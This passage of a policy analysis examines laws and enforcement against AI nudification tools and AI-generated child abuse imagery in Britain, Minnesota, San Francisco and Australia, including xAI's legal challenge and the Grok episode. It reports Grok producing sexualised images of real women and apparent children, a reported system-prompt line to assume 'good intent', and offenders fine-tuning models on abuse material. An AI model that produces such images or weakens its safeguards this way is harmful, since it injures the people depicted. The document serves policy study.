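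It is less certain whether the offences cover an adapter that contains only a likeness. If its maker used clothed photographs of an actress, fans might want it for film posters, and the file would look the same whatever they wanted it for. The reasonable person would have to judge its purpose from circumstances such as the sample pictures, the tags and the forum where the maker posted it, so the same file could be lawful on one site and criminal on another. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for a stranger to publish an adapter of a private person's likeness.

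Someone who downloads a ready-made adapter has not made it, but loading it alters the base model's output, so a prosecutor could argue that the user "adapts" the model. Hanson and Levitt wrote that the ban targets the people who design and supply tools rather than those who use them, which suggests that ministers did not intend this reading. A court could still adopt it, because the wording of the section would allow it.

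The argument matters less for CSAM, because possessing the adapter is enough. Once the offence is in force, a person who keeps an adapter on a hard drive will commit it even if they never load the adapter, unless a defence applies.

A model hub has some protection from both offences. The Act counts any service available over the internet as an internet service provider, and a provider is not guilty for storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A specific complaint from a victim could therefore end the hub's protection unless it promptly removes the file.

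### Why possession counts in only one offence

Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had reviewed the regulation of pornography, proposed a wider nudification ban that would have covered people who possess the tools. According to Hansard, Levitt opposed it because people who use the tools to create or share intimate images without consent already commit other offences. Levitt also said that many people use the tools on websites without downloading anything, so a possession offence would treat similar tools differently depending on how people accessed them.

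The second reason is weak, because the government supported the CSAM offence despite the same inconsistency. The first is stronger, because creating a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026. But police can use that offence only if they find evidence that someone has made or requested an image, whereas a possession offence would let them act on the tool alone.

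A better reason for the difference is that an adult may lawfully make a fake nude of themselves or of a consenting partner, so someone who owns a nudification tool may have done nothing wrong. Nobody has a comparable excuse for owning a model trained to produce CSAM.

### Operators abroad and the companies around them

Bertin also objected that the nudification offence would not extend beyond British apps. Levitt largely conceded the point, acknowledging that criminal offences typically apply only where prosecutors can establish UK jurisdiction. The offence does cover British nationals and companies abroad, but a foreign operator with a foreign company may be difficult to charge and even harder to arrest.

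The offence can have some effect even then, through the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social media and search services, supervised by the communications regulator Ofcom, to deal with illegal content. Levitt said that once supplying a nudification tool was a crime, those services would need systems to remove content that supplies or offers one. An advert can therefore become illegal content in Britain even if its author is overseas.

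ISD identifies app stores as the main gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act treats them as ancillary services, so unlike social media and search services, they don't have to assess the risk of illegal content. ISD wants ministers to use their existing powers to bring app stores fully within the Act.

ISD considers it uncertain whether Ofcom could use its business disruption powers against companies that process an operator's payments, especially in cryptocurrency. It asks regulators to clarify the responsibilities of financial and hosting companies, and suggests that the Financial Conduct Authority may need to intervene on cryptocurrency.

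Ofcom's guidance on protecting women and girls recommends automatic detection and fast removal of intimate images, but it is not legally binding. Companies' risk assessments on synthetic NCII are not public, and Ofcom's planned report on the companies' progress may not appear until mid-2027. ISD also wants more information about Ofcom's investigations, since outsiders can't tell which smaller sites it is already pursuing.

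New duties would not be enough by themselves. Search engines have had a duty to reduce illegal content since mid-2025, but ISD could still find nudification tools through them after it took effect. Bringing app stores under the same law would give Ofcom a power it lacks, but the experience with search suggests that Ofcom would also have to enforce the new duties.

### Testing a model without committing a crime

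Until this Act, developers in Britain risked breaking the law if they tested whether their models could produce CSAM. The direct test is to prompt a model for it, and if that works, the tester has made an illegal image. A minister's 2025 letter, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, describes companies as "legally blocked" from such tests or exposed to significant legal risk. They could not identify when a safeguard failed or confirm that a fix had worked.

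The Act lets the Secretary of State create a defence for government-authorised testers. An early version of the bill covered only CSAM. In November 2025 the government extended the power to extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to check models before release. According to the factsheet, ministers could also permit suitable organisations to possess CSAM generators for testing.

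The defence depends on regulations that Parliament must first approve in draft, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. A developer can't just start testing and invoke the Act afterwards. That caution is understandable, since an offender could otherwise claim to be a researcher, but a small university group may struggle to get authorisation.

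Testing before release is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because the developer can still decide not to publish it. Testing the unaltered model covers only part of the risk, because offenders fine-tune models. A realistic test would have to measure how easily someone could adapt the model for abuse. The regulations will be much more useful if they protect authorised testers who fine-tune models as well as those who only type prompts.

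Kidron objected that the defence gives companies "permission, not obligation" (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026). Her amendment would have required online services, including providers of generative AI, to assess whether people could use them to make CSAM. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on measures against it. The maximum penalty would have been £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

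The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, argued that it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. The opposition's Lord Davies asked what standard companies' own assessments would have to meet. These are fair objections to the drafting, but they don't address Kidron's main point. A voluntary test mostly attracts developers who already care about the result. According to the House of Commons Library (2026), the government instead took a power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce harm from AI tools. A future minister could therefore still impose such a duty without a new Act.

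### People who run models at home

Much of the British evidence on CSAM comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. The factsheet reports that the IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos during 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent, which implies only 13 the year before. The percentage is so high mainly because the starting number was so small, which makes it a poor guide to the size of the problem. The severity of the videos is a better reason for alarm, because 65 per cent fell into Category A, the most severe legal class, compared with 33 per cent of AI-generated images.

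The IWF also found direct signs that offenders adapt models themselves. In 2023 it discovered a guide that offenders had shared widely on dark web forums, which explained how to make CSAM with a mainstream image model. It also discovered a guide to training models on a personal collection of abuse images. It later found an anonymous webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. Each model can produce new abuse images of a child who has already been abused. Offenders sell such models for significant profits, according to the factsheet.

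These findings show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. IWF analysts can assess only material that they find or that someone reports, so they can't count images that a person makes at home and never shares. The totals also combine images from home computers with images from online services. Images of adults made at home are just as hard to count, and ISD considers this activity largely invisible to platform restrictions and payment measures.

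In 19 per cent of confirmed reports to the IWF's helpline for under-18s who want explicit images of themselves removed, some or all of the imagery had been altered. This gives a rough idea of the effect on victims, but it covers only young people who knew about an image and asked for help, so it is not an estimate for all children. "Altered" can also include ordinary photo editing, and the figure doesn't separate images made with an app from those made with a model on somebody's computer.

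The new CSAM offence can do little to stop such a person from making a first image, because police usually cannot know what a private computer is producing. Once they have seized it, a model trained on a named child would support a further charge with a maximum sentence of five years. This could matter a good deal if the owner has deleted or encrypted the images, because the model alone would be enough for that charge.

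Even a border search can miss new material. The Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains CSAM. A scan then takes about 15 seconds to check the device against a police database of known images. According to the factsheet, the scan can't detect abuse images that are missing from the database. A newly generated picture would normally be missing, so an officer would need some other reason to send the device for a full examination.

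The offence is more likely to prevent abuse when police catch someone who trains models for others, because one seller may supply many people who could not make an adapter themselves. Convicting a seller would stop that person from making more models, but buyers would still have the files they had already downloaded. The Act also extends the existing ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to guides for creating CSAM, although that change too was not in force on 25 August 2026.

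## Minnesota's ban and the Grok episode

A ban is far easier to enforce against xAI, the company behind Grok, than against someone who trains models at home. xAI is a large American company with a known address, and it runs Grok on its own servers, so it can change the service for every user at once. Minnesota's ban applied to Grok for two months in 2026, until an appeals court suspended the law.

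### Grok on X

On 24 December 2025, xAI made Grok's image tool free for all users of X, Elon Musk's social network, according to Open Class Actions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI*. Anyone could tag Grok under a post with a photo and ask it to alter the picture. Users soon used it to depict women in revealing bikinis and sexual positions. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, describes a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had used it to make an image of her and posted the result publicly.

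Grok made and distributed images in one step by posting them on X, whereas a nudification app sends the image to the customer, who may or may not share it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents children in a class action against xAI, cites this estimate. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota legislators that the 3 million were about 65 per cent of the images the tool made, which implies a total of about 4.6 million. The complaint that Open Class Actions describes has a similar total, more than 4.4 million in nine days. The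 sexualised share is less certain than the total because it depends on what researchers count as sexualised, which can include pictures that are not nudes, such as one of a woman in a bikini.

xAI limited the tool to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it added further safeguards, which were meant to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Lieff Cabraser objects that the first step left the feature running, and that xAI advertised a "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit. A paywall does have some use, since it turns away people who want a free picture on a whim and leaves a payment record for the rest. But it also means that the company earns money from whatever misuse remains.

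The class action also alleges that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, included an instruction to assume "good intent" when users wrote "teenage" or "girl". If that is true, xAI could have rewritten part of the problem in minutes.

Between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, ISD found over 428,000 posts that asked for changes to women's appearance. Over 33,000 of them dated from February and over 15,000 from March, so roughly 380,000 came before February. The count includes only public posts that ISD could get through the access platforms give to researchers. ISD counted requests, so a post may have led to no image, if Grok refused, or to several.

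ISD's count of requests over five months is a seventh of the estimated number of images for eleven days. Some of that gap could come from requests that produced several images, and the estimate isn't limited to edits of women's photographs. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that ISD found only some of the requests.

The decline after January may mean that the safeguards worked, but there are other possible explanations. Free users had lost access, the trend may have faded, and anyone who moved from public replies to Grok's own app would no longer have been counted. People were still posting about 500 requests a day in March, but posting a request takes little effort, so this doesn't prove that they got what they asked for.

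### What House File 1606 forbids

Minnesota's legislators had more than Grok in mind. At a hearing in February 2026, three women testified about a man they had known and trusted who had nudified pictures of them and dozens of other women. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the law, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

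House File 1606, the Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology*, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bars anyone from advertising such a service.

The law has no purpose test, so it applies equally to a general chatbot and a dedicated undressing site. It also has no equivalent of the EU's adequate safeguards or Britain's reasonable steps provisions. xAI reads the law as imposing strict liability, or liability without fault. The word "allow" leaves some room for a more lenient reading, since a company hasn't obviously allowed something that a user did by deliberately defeating its filter.

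Minnesota's law defines nudifying as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual. The law uses the definition of "intimate part" in the state's criminal code, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

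That list goes well beyond nudity, because a fake picture that puts a clothed woman in a bikini will usually show at least her inner thighs. The state's lawyers accept this. Their example contrasts a swimmer who chooses to appear in a speedo with a fully clothed person whom a tool has put in one, and the law covers only the fake. Minnesota's law therefore covers many of the January pictures that the EU's ban leaves out.

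The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a thousand nudified pictures could in theory cost $500 million. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside slightly more than that for possible litigation losses over Grok and other matters, according to the state's lawyers. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. Minnesota's courts can hear the case if either side lives in the state.

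#### Open models under the Minnesota law

The law exempts a tool that requires the user's technical skill, which it defines as a substantial use of individual skill and judgement in shaping the output. A conventional photo editor is exempt because the user does the work by hand.

It is less clear whether the law covers open-weight models. Installing one takes skill, but the definition concerns the skill needed to make the picture, and an editing model that undresses someone after a one-line instruction requires hardly any. On that reading, a developer or model hub that offers such a model is allowing users to download a nudification program. They could reply that a file of weights alone is neither a program nor a service. A hub could also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post, because the Minnesota law leaves that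 protection intact.

The rule against nudifying "on behalf of a user" might even cover forum volunteers who use their own computers to make images for strangers. The law doesn't seem to cover someone who makes a picture at home for himself, since he doesn't provide the tool to anyone else.

### The free-speech challenge

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent, but argues that a ban on the tools restricts far too much lawful speech. Not every civil liberties group agreed. In *HF 1606* (2026), the ACLU of Minnesota supported the bill as a way to deter the owners of websites and software.

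The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including pictures. Courts usually uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. A law that is neutral about content faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. It must serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Much of the case depends on which test applies.

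The state's lawyers argue that the law regulates what a tool can do, and that supplying a tool is not speech. They cite a federal appeals court that compared selling copyright-cracking tools to selling lock picks. Grok's users may be speaking when they make pictures, but the state argues that xAI can't invoke their rights because its own rules forbid them to nudify real people. xAI relies partly on a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The state replies that newspapers are speakers themselves, whereas xAI only provides a tool that other people use to make pictures.

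The claim that the law is content-neutral is hard to accept, because nobody can tell whether a tool has nudified someone without looking at what the picture shows. The state can answer that the Supreme Court has treated some laws as neutral even though officials must read or look at the speech to apply them, but applying those laws does not usually involve checking for nudity.

#### Satire, news and consent

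xAI also objects that the law has no exception for images with political, journalistic, artistic, scientific or medical value. One of its examples is a picture that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. The state's lawyers reply that anyone can still make that picture by hand in a program like Photoshop. They add that the law exempts satire altogether, because no reasonable person takes satire for fact.

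The second reply doesn't fit the law's wording very well. The test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, and a viewer who knows that a politician never fought in a boxing ring can still believe that the bare chest is his. The court may have to decide whether a man's chest counts as a "breast", and the state has suggested referring questions about the definition to the Minnesota Supreme Court.

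Consent makes no difference under the law either. The state's answer is that adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one. That is true, but in saying so the state concedes that the law prohibits some pictures nobody objects to. However, an exception for consent would be very easy to abuse, because an image tool usually can't check whether the person in a photograph has agreed. This practical argument is the best defence of the rule, though the state doesn't press it.

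#### Whether existing laws are enough

xAI argues that Minnesota could rely on less restrictive laws, including its own deepfake statute and the federal Take It Down Act. The state is on firmer ground here. A removal law helps only once someone has seen the image, and a prosecutor needs an offender who can be identified and brought to court. RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. The state also argues that the injury begins when the tool makes the image, before anyone shares it.

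Evidence from xAI also helps the state. One of the company's witnesses described nudification as an image-editing feature that xAI can disable selectively, and a ban is a much lighter burden if the company can switch off that feature and keep the rest.

xAI is mainly attacking the whole law instead of one particular use of it, and that is a difficult kind of case to win. It has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, and Minnesota may certainly apply the law to sexual images of real children. xAI could therefore be right about the shirtless politician and still lose.

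### Two months in force

On 31 July, the day before the law took effect, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it. He wrote in the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the rest of the lawsuit. He again counted the delay against xAI and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he described the constitutional issues as complex and left them for later.

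By then xAI had already changed Grok. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added location controls. The company also said its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state had risen by more than 10 per cent. These changes weakened xAI's request for urgent help, because it was already avoiding the conduct that could lead to fines.

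xAI's account is a little awkward for the company. Its rules already prohibited users everywhere from nudifying real people, and it told the appeals court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against such pictures. If those protections had fully worked, there would have been nothing left to disable in Minnesota. Perhaps the tool could still nudify people elsewhere, or perhaps xAI blocked a wider range of edits in Minnesota to be safe. The increase in moderation fits either explanation. If xAI did block harmless edits, that would support its complaint that the law suppresses lawful pictures.

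*xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reported on 9 September that Frank had also refused to suspend the law during the appeal. But on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges normally consider whether an appeal is likely to succeed before they grant such an order, so the panel may have had doubts about the law. Neither the panel nor Frank ruled that the law violates the First Amendment.

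The suspension also left xAI free to restore whatever it had switched off in Minnesota. A company can quickly add or remove safeguards that run on its own servers.

### Changing a service and recalling a file

xAI could take all of these steps on its own systems, without any cooperation from users. A developer whose model people have already downloaded has no equivalent.

| What xAI did | Whom it affected | With a downloaded model |
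| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited the image tool to paying users | People who had used it free on X | Nobody needs to pay the developer |
| Added safeguards on 14 January | Users of the tool on X | Only people who choose to install a new version get them |
| Disabled nudification in Minnesota | Users whom xAI located there | The developer doesn't know where the copies are |
| Suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 | The account holders | There are no accounts to suspend |

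The number of suspended accounts comes from xAI's complaint, which also mentions 244 arrests and more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. These figures show how much a company can observe when every request passes through its servers, though not how much misuse xAI missed. xAI has even sued users it accuses of evading its safeguards.

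A hosted provider can change its service for everyone, but a state law might not force it to. xAI limited its changes to Minnesota and applied them by user location, so a user in Ohio could still upload a photograph of a woman in Minneapolis. The law lets her sue in Minnesota in that case, so restricting only Minnesota's users would not have removed all of xAI's legal risk. A company facing that risk might eventually decide that one strict national version is cheaper than a separate version for each state.

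Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a court can still order the developer to stop publishing the model and a hub to take the file down. But an American injunction generally binds only the parties to the case and people who act together with them, not the thousands of strangers who already have a copy. The developer couldn't carry out an order to delete those copies, and a list of the original downloaders would help only a little, since people can pass the file on. Minnesota would have to find the owners one by one, and it would then need a law against possessing the model, because House File 1606 doesn't ban possession.

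## Lawsuits, domain seizures and withdrawals of service

Most nudification sites are services that an authority could shut down, unlike a model on a stranger's hard drive, but many of their operators, unlike xAI, hide who and where they are. Since 2024, authorities in the United States, Australia and Britain have acted against these operators and against sites that publish or sell the finished images, mostly under laws that don't mention nudification tools.

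| Date | Target | Legal basis | First result | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024, San Francisco | Owners of 16 nudification sites | California's Unfair Competition Law | Ten sites offline or blocked in California by June 2025 | Eleven by February 2026, but visits to one target more than doubled during 2025 |
| May 2025 | MrDeepFakes, a deepfake forum | None known; a supplier ended its service | Forum closed everywhere | Still closed in late 2025, while other forums grew |
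| September 2025, Australia | British provider of three nudification services | Codes on child sexual abuse material | Provider blocked Australians in November | Back by June 2026 with new owners and age checks |
| November 2025, Britain | Operator of one nudification site | Age-check duty in the Online Safety Act | £55,000 in penalties; the site had already blocked British users | San Francisco expected to win against the same operator by default |
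| May 2026, Australia | Three linked nudification services | Codes on age-restricted material | Services disabled logins for Australians | Free to return once they check ages |
| June 2026, United States | Two domains with hundreds of thousands of images and videos | Take It Down Act | Domains seized, one arrest in France | Google still listed their pages for ten European politicians in late September |
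| September 2026, New York | Twelve domains that sold celebrity deepfakes | Court order in a criminal investigation | Domains seized | Google still listed their pages for ten European politicians two weeks later |

### San Francisco's suit

On 15 August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, announced a lawsuit against the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudification sites (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). Louk, one of the city's lawyers on the case, writes in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (2026) that the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. The article gives only his personal views.

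California had no law aimed at nudification sites at the time. Chiu used the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a city attorney sue a business for breaking other laws, in this case the laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. In 2025 the state amended its law on sexual deepfakes to cover nudification sites explicitly.

The first difficulty was finding somebody to sue. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) named five companies, one person and 50 unknown defendants listed as "Does". The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reported that the office had not yet identified the owners of many of the sites. The office did not add more names until March 2025.

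The first settlement came in May 2025, when Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating any site of this kind. Both sites had let customers undress images of children as well as adults. The city's announcement of the settlement, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025), described ten sites as "offline or no longer accessible in California". *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* (Pena, 2025) reported that ten of the 16 had shut down, but the city's wording would also cover sites that block Californians and still work elsewhere.

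By February 2026 the number of original sites that had shut down had risen by only one, to 11. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that these sites had shut down "at least in California". His office had served papers on eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant never responds, against at least three companies. It was still trying to serve one more defendant 18 months after filing the suit. A company that ignored the lawsuit can also ignore the judgment, unless it keeps money or depends on a supplier within the court's jurisdiction.

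Traffic figures for one of the 16 targets suggest that pressure drove away most of its visitors after the suit began, but that its traffic later partly recovered. The site had about 26.9 million visits in the period the original complaint covers. If that period is the first half of 2024, the site averaged 4.5 million visits a month. Indicator found 1.98 million visits to its main domain in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. The figures may come from different counting methods, though, and they would miss anyone who moved to a second address.

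Meanwhile, ten of the top competing nudification sites together had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that Chiu's office has since also sent both companies cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps.

### Why operators are hard to reach

According to Louk, domain registries often list false or outdated details for a site's owner. Some operators rent virtual offices or give fake business addresses, and many work from countries such as Croatia, Estonia or China. The company, the server, the customer and the woman in the photograph may all be in different countries, so a court in any one of them has power over only part of the business.

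In October 2023 a teenager in New Jersey discovered that a classmate had used a nudification site on her Instagram photos and shared the results on Snapchat. She knew who had done it, which is unusual, but prosecutors brought no charges, partly because the classmate and the witnesses wouldn't hand over their devices. She sued the classmate in 2024. In October 2025 she sued the site, the same one whose traffic had recovered. According to her complaint, a company in the British Virgin Islands owns it and people in Belarus run it, using false names and other companies' payment accounts.

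Operators can start again even after a court has identified them. A new domain costs a few dollars, and some operators already run several sites. If the authorities also seized the server, the operator could rent another and download the model again. According to the city's complaint, quoted by KQED, earlier releases and versions trained on pornography "continue to circulate online" when developers add safeguards to a new release.

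But an operator who can download the model again still has to win back customers. A new site has no position in search results, no saved links and no accounts with unused credits, and it has to find companies that will serve it. This may be why some closures last. San Francisco's count of inaccessible sites did not fall between June 2025 and February 2026, so few of them can have returned under their old names, though the count would not show whether a site had reopened under a new one. Some domain registrars and registries were also willing to help the city by taking sites down.

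Briver's settlement should be harder to evade than a closure alone. The injunction applies to the company and its owners, whatever domain they use, so opening another site would violate a court order. Chiu could get the injunction only because his office had found out who they were.

### Leaving one country at a time

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, formally warned a British company for failing to take steps against child sexual abuse material, as the regulator's mandatory industry codes require. The regulator did not need to prove that anyone had nudified a particular person. According to eSafety, the company's three services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians and offered options for "schoolgirl" images. The company had blocked Australian users by 27 November, the date that Cyber Daily gives for the regulator's announcement.

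The three services later returned under new owners and with age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, from June 2026. A separate set of codes, on age-restricted material, requires such checks. The regulator therefore counts the three among the seven most-used nudification services that have either left Australia or taken steps to comply.

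Whether a service leaves or complies makes a big difference to the person in the photograph. An age check keeps out schoolboys, which matters a lot because many of the known Australian cases happened in schools, but it does not establish that a woman has agreed to let an adult customer make a fake nude image of her.

The June announcement concerned three more services, one of which had 50,000 Australian visits a month. In May, eSafety gave the company 14 days to introduce age checks, with a possible penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The company instead blurred its pages and disabled logins for Australians, and said it would stay offline until it had the checks. eSafety said a provider in Argentina had not answered its first approach. When a provider doesn't respond, eSafety can order search engines to remove the service from their results.

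Ofcom has had a similar experience in Britain. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that the regulator fined Itai Tech, one of the San Francisco defendants, £50,000 for having no effective age checks and £5,000 for not answering a request for information. The site had blocked British users shortly after Ofcom opened its investigation, and Ofcom took this into account in setting the fine. Blocking a country is a small concession for an operator, which keeps its software and its other customers and can return later.

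A 2026 law gives Australia's regulator, eSafety, a more suitable power. It can issue removal and blocking notices for apps and sites "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Such a service should no longer be able to avoid enforcement just by checking its customers' ages. The words "or used" could also cover a general image tool whose customers mostly make fake nudes, even if its developer intended it for something else.

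### Seizing the address

A domain name is an entry in a registry that tells browsers which server to contact. When the authorities seize one, visitors see an official notice instead of the site. The server, its files and the operator stay where they were. An American court can order the seizure of even a foreign site's domain if it ends in .com, because an American company runs the .com registry.

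In June 2026, federal authorities made their first seizure under the Take It Down Act, taking two .com domains that had published fake sexual images and videos of famous women, including heads of state, athletes and journalists. The investigation started with a tip from the Italian police, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). American investigators shared their evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. French police then arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

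The arrest probably did more than the seizure to prevent a relaunch. Someone with a copy of the files could put them under a new address in a day, but this would be hard to do in police custody and without money.

In September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 domains that sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, mostly public figures. His office described it as the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The office promised to watch for the same sites under different domains, so it evidently thinks they could return. Bragg declined to say whether anyone would be arrested or charged (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026).

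All 14 domains belonged to sites that published or sold finished images. Seizure works well against such sites because the Take It Down Act makes publishing the images a crime, and the pictures on the site are the evidence. The act doesn't forbid supplying a nudification app, so prosecutors who want to seize an app's domain need another law.

### The forum that lost its supplier

The largest closure happened without any known court order. MrDeepFakes, founded in 2018, let people watch sexual deepfakes and pay others to make them. CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down* reports that researchers described it as the most prominent marketplace of its kind. In early May 2025, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), its homepage was replaced by a notice stating that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that lost data prevented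 the site from continuing. In *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, 404 Media could not establish which provider it was or why it had left. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, though the timing may be a coincidence.

The forum may have stayed closed because it lost data. Without a backup, a forum can't replace years of videos and user accounts, whereas a nudification app can download a replacement model for free.

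Its users had other places to go. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one event and followed three other sites for 23 weeks afterwards. One was the anonymous forum 4chan, and they left the other two unnamed. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a method called synthetic control. It takes a site's other pornographic sections, which have little to do with deepfakes, and finds the mixture that best matches the deepfake section's activity before the event. The same mixture then gives the expected activity afterwards:

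$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j X_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $X_{j,t}$ is the number of posts in comparison section $j$ in week $t$, and $w_j$ is that section's share of the mixture. The estimated effect is the actual number of posts minus $\hat{Y}_t$.

On the first unnamed site, the deepfake section had on average 737 more posts a week than expected, and 111 more newly active contributors. The second had 103 more posts a week tagged "AI-generated" than expected, but the number tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly. 4chan's request board had about 3,300 extra posts a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 of the board's opening posts and found that 86.1 per cent asked for synthetic sexual images. Most of these seemed to target private people, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

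To check whether chance could explain the gaps, they repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the affected one. The first site's deepfake section differed from its estimate more sharply than any of the 26 others. The 4chan result is less certain, because there were only ten sections to compare and the whole site had been offline for 11 days just before the vote.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved the activity elsewhere, and that the activity also kept growing. Growth appears to be the larger factor. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in seven years, about 134 a week, and the increase on the first unnamed site alone was more than five times that average. The forum was probably busier than average near the end, but its former users can hardly account for the whole increase.

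Better and cheaper image tools could have produced much of the increase without any closure. They would have raised the number of deepfakes but not the amount of ordinary pornography in the comparison sections, and the method would attribute the whole difference to the event. On the first site, the rise also began in mid-March, weeks before the vote. The two researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British compliance deadline. The study is good evidence that closing the best-known forum did not reduce activity on the others, but much weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth.

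### Removing the images

Closing a site does not delete the pictures that people have already saved and posted elsewhere. A victim needs the platforms showing those pictures to remove them.

The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of a person without consent, with up to two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three if the person is a child. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to give people a way to report such images and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, and Louk reports that penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

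Britain has enacted a rule with the same deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues. The EU's Digital Services Act, data protection law and 2026 amendments to the AI Act set no fixed deadline.

The 48-hour rule leaves time for a picture to spread widely before a platform has to remove it. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had more than 45 million views on X in the 17 hours before they came down. Under the rule, X could have left them up for another 31 hours, even if somebody had reported them in the first minute. The deadline is more useful for a picture that would otherwise stay on a large platform for years.

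The duty also applies only after a request, and sites that already ignore the law may ignore requests too. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on the three sites they studied, but their data end in September 2025, eight months before the American duty began.

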